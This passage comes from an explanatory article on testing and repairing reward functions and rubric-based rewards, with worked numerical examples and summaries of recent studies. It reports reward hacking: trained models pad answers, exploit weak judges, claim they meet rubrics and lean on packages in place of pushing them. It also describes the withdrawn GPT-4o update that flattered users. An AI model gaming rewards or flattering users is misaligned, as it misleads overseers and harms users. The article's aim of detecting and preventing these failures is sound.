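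| Reward compared with the true one | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Average return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward with shaping | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Same, but random values for impossible moves | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC puts the reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned from reward values, although the reward learned from preferences led to a far worse policy. DARD puts them in the right order, but noise can distort its distance when all the moves available from a state earn nearly the same reward. A taxi reward with ten decisions a second could easily have this problem.

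The main limitation of both methods is that they need a reference reward. A designer who is hand-tuning an objective usually doesn't have one. They can measure the distance between two versions of their own objective, but this won't show which is better, and two versions that share a mistake may be very close. Even a reference designed by experts may be a poor guide. Ma and colleagues found that how strongly their generated rewards correlated with GT Sophy's reward was only weakly related (a correlation of −0.18) to the finishing positions of the agents trained on them.

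Researchers also calculate the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient using a reference reward instead of people's judgements. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) does this for several reward-learning methods. One of them, PEBBLE, gets 0.88 for a running task but 0.35 for keeping a humanoid standing, so a high coefficient on one task doesn't guarantee a high one on another.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses the coefficient to test a method for designing rewards without running anything in the environment. Language models first choose what to measure. For pandemic rules, this might be the number of critically ill people and the strictness of the lockdown. A program then invents trajectories by picking a plausible total for each measurement. A judge compares pairs of these trajectories, and the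 program finds weights that fit the judge's answers.

In one insulin-dosing task, with a language model as the judge, this method reached a coefficient of 0.85, compared with 0.27 for a language model that wrote a reward directly from the same description of the goal. In a traffic task the method did worse, with a coefficient of about 0 compared with 0.27. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues calculated the coefficients from 500 trajectories collected while training a policy on the reference reward. These trajectories may include little of the behaviour that a faulty reward would encourage. The researchers also didn't use human judges or train policies on the finished rewards, so the coefficients measure agreement with a known formula, not success at the task.

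### When judges disagree

People make mistakes and want different things, so even a good objective won't reach a coefficient of 1. When Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew Gran Turismo to compare pairs of agents, the participants agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. The model used to judge the agents in the experiments matched people's judgements 74.1% of the time.

Suppose the judges share the same standard but each makes independent mistakes on about 12% of pairs. Two judges would then agree about 78.5% of the time, and a perfect objective would agree with a single judge on 88% of pairs, a coefficient of 0.76. A designer who kept adjusting the constants to get above that would be fitting the judge's mistakes. The designer can estimate this limit by asking two or more people to judge some of the same pairs.

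People may also disagree because they prioritise different things, such as speed or good sportsmanship. In that case, collecting more judgements wouldn't produce a single correct ranking. Calculating a separate coefficient for each person would at least show whose preferences the objective matches.

### When the pairs are too similar

Accurate judgements can still be misleading if the pairs don't represent the texts the score will be used on. On the 50 pairs of short news summaries, the summary score's coefficient of agreement with people's judgements is 0.88, but the coefficient for length alone is 0.84. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't reveal that the score fails on long reports.

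Muslimani and colleagues recommend including trajectories with clearly different behaviour, such as those from partly trained agents with different rewards. For summaries, the designer could add long reports and summaries that are complete but unusually long or short. This helps only if someone thinks of the right differences to include.

### Errors at the top of the ranking

The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, but training pushes a system towards the outcomes with the highest scores. Suppose an objective ranks 100 taxi drives perfectly, except that it puts the worst drive first. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are in the wrong order, so the coefficient is 0.96. Another objective puts the best ten drives first, in the right order, and ranks the other 90 at random. Its coefficient is only about 0.19, but a program that picked the highest-scoring drive would get the best one.

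Adding easy pairs can also hide a serious error. Knox's example reward has a coefficient of 0.67. Adding 94 pairs that the reward ranks correctly would raise the coefficient to 0.98, but the reward would still accept just as many crashes.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend judging the whole ranking because it tests the reward on more than the best outcomes observed. The lower part of the ranking matters when training starts from scratch, but ranking those outcomes correctly can't make up for an error at the top. A designer should therefore check the top separately, for example by asking people to compare the ten highest-scoring outcomes with ten from the middle. With the 100 taxi drives, people would soon find that the top-ranked drive was the worst. However, a trained system could still find higher-scoring outcomes outside the sample.

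## What happens when a system is trained to maximise the score?

An objective can rank every existing example correctly and still cause bad behaviour once a system trains on it. The examples contain only what people or earlier systems happened to produce, whereas a training algorithm searches for whatever scores highest. If the objective gives far too high a score to some rare kind of outcome, training is likely to make that kind common. The score then rises in ways that don't serve the intended outcome, which researchers call reward hacking.

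### One exploitable term

Suppose a program scores a news summary's coverage from 0 to 100 by looking for keywords from each main point, and an editor also rates the summaries from 0 to 100. For ordinary summaries, the score equals the editor's rating, and the ratings are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. One in every 1,000 summaries from the language model is a bare list of keywords, which the program scores at 100 but the editor rates at 20.

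A set of 50 preference pairs contains 100 summaries. There is a 90% chance that none of them is a keyword list, and the score then agrees with the editor on every pair. A held-out set of the same size is just as likely to miss the problem. Now let the model write several summaries and keep the one with the highest score:

| Summaries to choose from | Chance of at least one keyword list | Average score of the winner | Editor's average rating of the winner |
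|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 1% | 66 | 65 |
| 100 | 10% | 77 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 94 | 43 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 100 | 20 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 summaries works well, but choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 is worse than picking one at random. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, credit Gao, Schulman and Hilton with measuring this rise and fall in quality for learned reward models in 2023.

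Training can search much more widely than this. In one medical experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a model went through 12,519 prompts five times and wrote 16 answers to each prompt every time, for a total of about a million answers. Training also makes high-scoring answers more likely, so keyword lists wouldn't stay at one in 1,000 answers.

### How much of a rising score is real?

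That study, published by Scale AI researchers in May 2026, measured how much of the rise in a rubric reward was real improvement. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using a training judge's marks on the criteria to determine the reward. A panel of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same criteria on test answers, but only for evaluation.

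The researchers trained on each subject twice, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated an exploitation rate:

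exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

Here w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge accepts the criterion now but rejected it at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if all three panel judges reject it. Suppose the training judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with a weight of 3. The rate is then 3/10, or 30%. The measure is conservative, since the rate would be 0 if even one panel judge had accepted that criterion.

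| | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the whole panel rejected about two thirds, by weight, of the newly credited criteria. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, so using a larger model didn't prevent the problem.

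The rate could also rise because real improvements became rarer, so the judge's ordinary mistakes made up a larger share of the new credit. But an outside test suggests that the answers did get worse. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. The training judge's score did not show the decline, since in all four runs it peaked at or next to the last checkpoint.

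The researchers used language models to classify 53,447 incorrect credits. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

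The panel can be wrong too. On a measure of agreement with human experts that gives equal weight to passes and failures, its members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, about the same as the strong training judge, which scored 80. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The panel's members agreed with one another on at least 95% of criteria, far more often than they agreed with people, so they may share some mistakes. Each setting had only one training run.

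The study includes one check that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers then calculate how probable the same model makes those answers when it can't see the rubric:

gap = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question and rubric)]

They average the logarithms over tokens. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model learns to answer the way it would if it could see the rubric. In all four runs the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. It can therefore help a designer decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because answers written with the rubric are the standard it is measured against.

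### When the rubric is at fault

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. The Scale AI researchers had the panel models compare the original medical model with the one trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The same models made both comparisons, so the reversal must come largely from the rubric's criteria. The table gives the panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

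| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose with it. The researchers point out that these are correlations and don't prove that the balance of the rubric made the answers worse.

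The comparison without a rubric wasn't neutral either. Its instructions told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This may have favoured the original model, and no human raters scored the answers as a check.

One response is to make padding costly. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) combines coverage with precision, the share of an answer's content that is both necessary and correct. It uses a weighted harmonic mean, which with equal weights is

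2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

An answer with a coverage of 0.9 and a precision of 0.3 gets a reward of 0.45, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.60. Higher coverage can't fully compensate for low precision, although it could if the reward were the sum of the two.

### How easy criteria make up for a critical one

The weighted sum lets points on some criteria make up for points lost on others. Suppose the rubric for a question about a baby's fever has ten criteria worth one point each. One asks for the right decision about urgent care, and the other nine ask for routine advice, such as giving fluids. An answer with the right decision and four pieces of routine advice scores 0.5. An answer that gets the decision wrong but includes all nine pieces of advice scores 0.9.

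The routine criteria are also easier to learn, since mentioning fluids more often takes little skill, while recognising an emergency takes medical reasoning. Raising the chance of meeting any one criterion by 20 percentage points adds the same 0.02 to the average reward, so training is likely to improve performance on the routine criteria first.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, tests a remedy called ProRubric. A language model sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical protocol. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. It loses that credit if it matches the group's failure clause, such as "delays urgent care".

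Suppose the first group contains the decision about urgent care and the four pieces of advice from the first answer, and the second group contains the other five criteria. Both answers now score 0.5. The second answer loses its lead but doesn't fall behind, because the reward still adds up the groups.

Grouping also changes which improvements pay. If the model meets the criteria independently of one another, a small increase in the chance of meeting one criterion raises the average reward at this rate:

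rate = (group's share of the weight) × (chance of meeting all the group's other criteria)

Under the plain sum, the expected score rises at a rate of 0.1 with the probability of meeting any one of the ten criteria. With two groups of five, the rate is 0.5 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.03 if the model meets each of the other four criteria in the group half the time, and 0.5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.33 if it meets each 90% of the time. The model therefore gains little from meeting easy criteria scattered across the groups and much more from completing a group.

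*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares several medical rewards using a 4-billion-parameter model. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
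|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, adjusted weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups with the original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One grade for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the reward for formatting didn't help, though adjusting the weights is how most designers would respond.

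Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, so missing criteria can't be the whole explanation for reward hacking with rubrics. ProRubric did no better than a single grade for the whole checklist, which suggests that the main benefit comes from no longer adding up separate scores for each criterion.

All these trained models still scored lower on appropriateness than the untrained one, partly because the untrained model gave cautious answers that covered little. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum. They disagreed about whether ProRubric improved on the untrained model. The results also depend on the subject. In writing tasks, training on the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points.

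### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang and colleagues keep the weighted sum but vary which criteria count. Their method, rubric dropout, removes a random share of the criteria at each training step but always keeps at least three. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards are still comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is dropped. Shan and Shao interpret rubric exploitation as overfitting to one fixed estimate of the right criteria, and dropout varies that estimate.

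Suppose the method drops each criterion with probability f. An answer's lead over the average answer to the same prompt then shrinks to 1 − f of its original size on average, but the lead also becomes noisy:

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × Σ (w × lead on the criterion)²

Suppose f is 0.5 and two answers each lead by 6 points, one on a single criterion and the other by 1 point on each of six criteria. Both lead by 3 points on average after dropout, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first and 1.2 for the second. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from the answer that is better in many ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why dropout might work and don't claim to have established it.

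In one study, models were trained against a cheap judge, and a stronger judge evaluated them on other benchmarks every 20 steps. Without dropout, the cheap judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter medical model rose to 72%, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

Dropping half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. This dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, and the peaks were similar with and without it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would therefore have given a better model than continuing to train with dropout. But a designer needs the stronger judge to find the peak, and that judge costs about 20 times as much.

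Most settings had only one run, so luck may explain some of the smaller gains. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with 50% dropout, and it scored 26.2% and 23.1%. That 3.1-point difference is larger than the 8-billion-parameter medical model's gain of 1.9 points. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none.

Duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria ask for nearly the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together, which raises the chance that all three are absent to 50%. This grouped version scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in their six comparisons, although ordinary dropout scored higher in an earlier pair of runs for the 4-billion-parameter medical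 model.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Combined rewards have also failed in a product with millions of users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Adding a component can reduce the influence of the others even if the designer doesn't change their weights.

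Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The user trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the new reward. If people tend to reward agreement, a more agreeable model would do well on both the trials and the reward.

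OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It gave no weights and no comparison with a model trained without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed.

### Testing the objective under pressure

A designer can look for these failures before starting a long training run. This requires an independent measure that wasn't used in tuning or training, such as ratings from people or from a stronger judge that doesn't see the rubric. The designer then increases the optimisation in stages and plots the average score and the independent measure at each stage.

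The simplest way to find out is to generate many answers to each prompt and keep the highest-scoring of 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on. Another is to train briefly and save the model every 25 steps or so. If the system can follow instructions, the designer can also tell it to maximise the score, as Tsymbalov and colleagues did in the GRACE-DS experiments.

The warning sign is a score that keeps rising while the independent measure levels off or falls. A constant gap between the two is less worrying, because one judge may be stricter than the other. A higher training score is also not a reason to prefer one training method to another. In *STAR-GRPO* (2026), a new method had a lower training score than standard training (0.549 compared with 0.564) but a higher score from an independent judge (0.317 compared with 0.271).

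The components are also worth plotting separately, because the total can hide a fall in some of them. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some parts of a rubric score systematically fell while the total rose.

The designer should then read the highest-scoring answers. In a science experiment, *OPD Before RL* (2026) searched two models' answers for phrases such as claims that the answer was correct or met the rubric. The search flagged 75.2% of one model's answers. When the judge marked the flagged answers again, with instructions not to give credit for such claims alone, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The search flagged only 1.7% of answers from the other model, which had been prepared differently before reinforcement learning, and its score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. The two models' original scores were similar, but reading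 a few answers from each would probably have revealed the difference.

Checking the score with edited answers takes even less compute, because it requires no training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applies several edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Under the weighted sum, naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, so a model could gain by making both changes. But edits, like other counterfactual inputs, miss shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

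The amount of work the full test requires varies widely. Each main training run in the Scale AI study used 16 high-end graphics processors for about a day and a half. Evaluating 300 answers with three panel judges at about 20 checkpoints then required about 18,000 gradings. Choosing the best of 64 answers to each of 300 prompts requires no training, but it does require scoring 19,200 answers. The designer needs the more laborious independent measure only for the chosen answers.

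The result depends on how hard the optimiser searches. A designer needs about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that affects one answer in 1,000, and about 30,000 for a flaw that affects one in 10,000. Selecting among answers also can't reveal behaviour that the model would learn only through training.

A short training run can also miss a failure. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps, so a brief test would have caught the problem. But in the medical run with the weak judge, the HealthBench score kept improving until step 200, and in the medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 240. In both runs, a 50-step test would have shown the score and the independent measure rising together. If the real training run will be longer than the test, the designer should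 keep taking the independent measure throughout it.

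## What are the checks worth once the objective has been tuned to pass them?

A designer who finds a fault will usually change the objective until it passes the check. Suppose the taxi score has no collision penalty, so a crash halfway through a 10 km trip scores higher than a parked car. The designer adds a penalty of 6 and the objective passes, although a crash halfway through a 50 km trip would still score 19, which is more than the parked car scores. The designer chose the penalty to fix the 10 km trip, so ranking that trip correctly is little evidence that the objective ranks other trips correctly.

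A check that covers every case keeps its value even after the objective has been tuned to pass it. For example, on trips of up to 50 km, no car can earn more than 50 points before it crashes, so any penalty above 50 gives every car that crashes a lower score than the parked car. This is true whether the designer worked it out before tuning or after a failure. But checks based on a sample, such as preference pairs, test runs or a judge's marks, lose some of their value each time the designer uses the results to choose the next version.

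### The best of fifty versions

Suppose a designer tries 50 versions of an objective on the same 100 preference pairs. Every version would agree with people on 70% of all possible pairs, so none is better than the others. On a sample of 100 pairs, chance gives each result a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 4.6 percentage points

If the versions make independent errors, the best of the 50 results will average about 80%, or about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. On new pairs, the winning version would fall back to about 70%.

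| Versions tried | Best result on 100 pairs | Best result on 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 77% | 72% |
| 50 | 80% | 73% |
| 500 | 83% | 74% |

Versions of a hand-tuned objective are usually similar and get many of the same pairs wrong, which reduces the effect. If their results had a correlation of 0.75, the best of 50 would average about 75%. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the general problem with a cartoon about testing jelly beans for a link with acne. Anyone who tests enough colours will eventually find one that looks significant.

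The damage can be much greater when the designer uses each result to decide what to do next. Suppose 50 candidate terms each rank pairs by coin toss. The designer tests them on the 100 pairs, gives a weight of 1 to those that were right more often than wrong and −1 to the rest, and adds them up. With its sign chosen this way, each term is right on about 54% of the test pairs, and the sum is right on about 71%. The sum is right on only half of new pairs. The single best term would have been right on only 61% of the test pairs. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe a similar result from a simulation by Freedman, in which selecting the variables that look significant and then fitting a regression to the same data finds relationships where none exist.

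### Protecting a test set

The simplest protection is to set aside some judged pairs until the tuning is over and then use them once. The main drawback is that the designer can't learn from these judgements while tuning. A hundred such pairs also measure agreement only to within about 9 percentage points either way, and halving that margin takes 400 pairs. If the objective fails, the designer can still fix it, but testing the fix requires a new set of unused pairs.

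Keeping a log of every version takes almost no effort and makes it possible to work out how much luck to allow for. A single version with a true agreement of 70% has less than a 5% chance of getting 78 or more of 100 pairs right. With 50 such versions, the threshold has to be 84 to keep the chance that any of them reaches it below 5%, so a best result of 80 isn't strong evidence that a version's true agreement is above 70%.

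Dwork and colleagues point out that this correction is easy only if the list of versions doesn't depend on the test results. For the worthless terms, the log would contain 51 entries, one for each of the 50 terms and one for their sum. After allowing for 51 attempts, the designer would put the chance of reaching 71% by luck at about one in a thousand. But different results would have led to a different sum, and 2⁵⁰ sums were possible. Each adaptive choice multiplies the number of analyses that could follow, as Google explained when announcing related research. For 2⁵⁰ objectives and 100 pairs, Hoeffding's inequality allows a gap of up to 44 percentage points between the test result and the true rate, so 71% is no evidence that the sum is any good.

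Using fresh pairs for each version solves this problem, because earlier results contain no information about the quirks of new pairs. But testing fifty versions on 100 pairs each takes 5,000 judgements, or more than 80 hours at one minute per judgement. Choosing the version with the best result still favours lucky versions, so the winner needs one more test on fresh pairs.

Dwork and colleagues designed a method called Thresholdout for reusing a held-out set. The designer can study the tuning set freely but can access the held-out set only through a program. The program compares each version's average results on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, the program returns the tuning-set result, and the designer learns only that the two are close. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with noise added and deducts one from a budget. The program stops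 answering when the budget runs out.

The method's mathematical guarantee requires a very large held-out set. Suppose the designer wants to test 50 versions, with a 95% chance that every answer is within 10 percentage points of the truth. With a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.3 million held-out pairs. About 380 pairs would be enough if the 50 versions were fixed in advance. The 1.3 million figure comes from a worst-case proof, so a smaller set may work well in practice, but without the guarantee.

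A second method by Dwork and colleagues, SparseValidate, is more practical for a small project. The program reports only "pass" or "fail" and stops after a set number of failures. If it stops after the third failure, 50 tests can lead the designer to at most 20,875 different versions, and about 680 pairs are enough for the same 10-point accuracy. However, the designer learns very little from each failure and needs new pairs after the third. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Blum and Hardt used a related argument to keep the leaderboards of machine learning competitions accurate.

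### Treating the written reward as evidence

Free retuning can damage parts of an objective that already worked. Some methods therefore keep the written reward and change how the system uses it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward as evidence about the designer's goal. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind:

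P(written reward | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the resulting behaviour under the goal)

The constant β sets how good the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot whose designer thought about dirt and grass but forgot about lava. In a smaller version with invented numbers, the designer's map shows that the robot can reach its target over 6 squares of dirt or 4 squares of grass. The designer sets a reward of −1 for each square of dirt and −2 for each square of grass, and leaves lava at 0. The robot takes the dirt route, which scores −6, because the grass route scores −8.

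Suppose the designer's only alternative was a reward that would have sent the robot over the grass, and let β be 1. If the designer's goal has the same values for dirt and grass as the written reward, the probability of writing this reward is

e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 0.88

If grass were no worse than dirt, the grass route would be worth −4, and the probability would be only 0.12. The table shows four possible goals that were equally likely beforehand. Dirt is worth −1 under all of them.

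| Value of grass | Value of lava | Probability of writing this reward | Probability of the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.88 | 32% |
| −2 | −100 | 0.88 | 32% |
| −2 | +100 | 0.88 | 32% |
| −1 | 0 | 0.12 | 4% |

The written reward is evidence about grass but not about lava, because the designer's map had no lava. On a new map, the robot can cross either 3 squares of lava or 10 squares of dirt. Under the written reward, the lava route scores 0 and the dirt route −10, so the robot would cross the lava. Averaging over the four goals gives the same two scores. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot compare the worst cases, which are −300 for lava and −10 for dirt, so it takes the dirt route.

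The same reasoning applies to the summary score. The good short summary scores higher than the bad one with a length weight of either 0.002 or 0.02, so the designer's choice of 0.02 is weak evidence against 0.002. The long reports are ranked differently under the two weights, so a program that made this inference would treat those rankings as uncertain.

In simulated grid worlds, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their robot avoided lava much better than one that followed the written reward literally. Their method also helped when two sensors had agreed on the designer's map but disagreed on the new one, where the robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. Both robots did worse when a classifier labelled the terrain first. The classifier was fairly likely to mistake some lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The labels also made the other robot's inference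 harder, because they weren't a weighted sum of the raw sensor readings.

A robot this cautious also avoids good surprises, such as lava that is really worth +100, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. Their method handles only rewards that are weighted sums, has to solve a planning problem during the inference, and hasn't been tried with human designers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the possible goals can take a different form from the rewards a designer can write. But both papers assume that the written reward worked well in the environments the designer had in mind, so the inference starts from a false assumption if the reward failed even there.

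### Adding a learned correction

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, drop that assumption and learn a correction from preferences:

repaired reward = written reward + g

The correction g is a neural network that gives a number to each move, and it starts at zero. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. A judge picks the better trajectory in each pair, and the method fits g to all the judgements so far by minimising a loss with three parts:

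loss = disagreement with the judgements + λ₁ × (average of g² for both trajectories, over pairs the written reward ranked correctly) + λ₂ × (average of g² for the better trajectory, over pairs it ranked wrongly)

Here g is the total correction for a trajectory. The second part discourages changes where the written reward was already right. The third favours fixing a wrong ranking by lowering the worse trajectory instead of raising the better one. For example, the taxi that circled a block scored 11 and the direct trip scored 10. Adding 2 points to the direct trip or taking 2 from the detour would fix the order, but the third part favours penalising the detour. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as judgements accumulate, so the method can still make other changes if the evidence for them is strong.

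Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulated pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, and on a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. All four written rewards led to bad behaviour. In the traffic task, the reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the trained cars blocked a slip road to keep motorway traffic moving fast. After two rounds of repair, the method did better than every alternative on three tasks and matched a reward learned entirely from preferences on the traffic task. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks and always outperformed the reference policy.

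The choice of comparisons mattered too. A rival method that also learned a correction compared only trajectories from its current policies. In the tomato world, the written reward function rewarded visits to a sprinkler that made the tomatoes look watered when they weren't. The policy headed for the sprinkler, so the rival method learned to assign value to the few tomatoes on the way and never explored the rest.

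The method needs many judgements. Each round used 361 pairs for the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. At one minute per pair, a person would need about 104 hours for a single pandemic round. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated the judgements from the true reward, with some noise, because asking experts would have cost too much. Each result is an average of only three runs. With longer training on the repaired rewards, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task.

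Each round adds new comparisons involving the latest policy, where new faults are most likely to appear. But the method then fits the correction to those comparisons, so a final test still needs pairs the method hasn't used.

### When a language model does the tuning

A language model can also write a reward as program code and revise it based on the results. Eureka, a 2023 system, writes several rewards, trains a policy on each, keeps the best reward and revises it using statistics such as the average value of each term. The Gran Turismo study described earlier used a similar loop. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adds a model that can process images. Its system, RDA, divides the instruction into subtasks, analyzes videos of each trained policy, assesses each subtask and revises the reward to fix what went wrong.

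Lee and colleagues tested the system on 12 tasks for a robot arm and 4 for a humanoid robot. Success is the share of runs that pass the benchmark's own test, such as a package reaching its target. Alignment is a rating from 0 to 1 of how well the behaviour in the videos follows the instruction.

| Reward | Arm: success | Arm: alignment | Humanoid: success | Humanoid: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
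| Hand-written | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | Slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

The two automated systems had similar success rates on the humanoid tasks but very different alignment. In one task, the instruction was to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka's robot threw the package. RDA's robot reached 100% success early on by leaning on the package with its torso, but its alignment was only 0.30. RDA then changed the code so that moving the package earned a reward only when both hands were touching it, and after further revisions alignment rose to 0.68. Someone who checked only the success rate couldn't have distinguished leaning from pushing, and would have had no reason to keep revising the code after the first perfect score.

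The alignment ratings aren't fully independent of the tuning. GPT-5 chose between the rewards, and GPT-4.1, an older model from the same company, gave the final ratings. The two models may share preferences, and the comparison included no human ratings. But the difference between throwing a package and pushing it is clear enough that shared preferences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Automation also makes it faster to overuse a check. RDA tries 4 or 8 rewards in each of five rounds, so it chooses among 20 or 40 rewards based on one model's marks. In tests on two tasks, raising the number of rewards per round from 1 to 8 raised alignment from 0.46 to 0.84 and success from 0.20 to 1.00. No model judges success, so lucky marks can't explain all of the improvement. But every extra reward requires another training run, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that RDA succeeds less often than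 Eureka on some tasks.

### Should anyone tune an objective by hand?

The main argument for a written objective is that people can read it and correct it. Requiring both hands to touch the package is a small change to the code, and anyone who reads the code can see what the change does. Simple arithmetic was enough to show that several published driving rewards gave a crash a higher score than a parked car. Written rewards also run quickly when thousands of simulations have to be scored at once.

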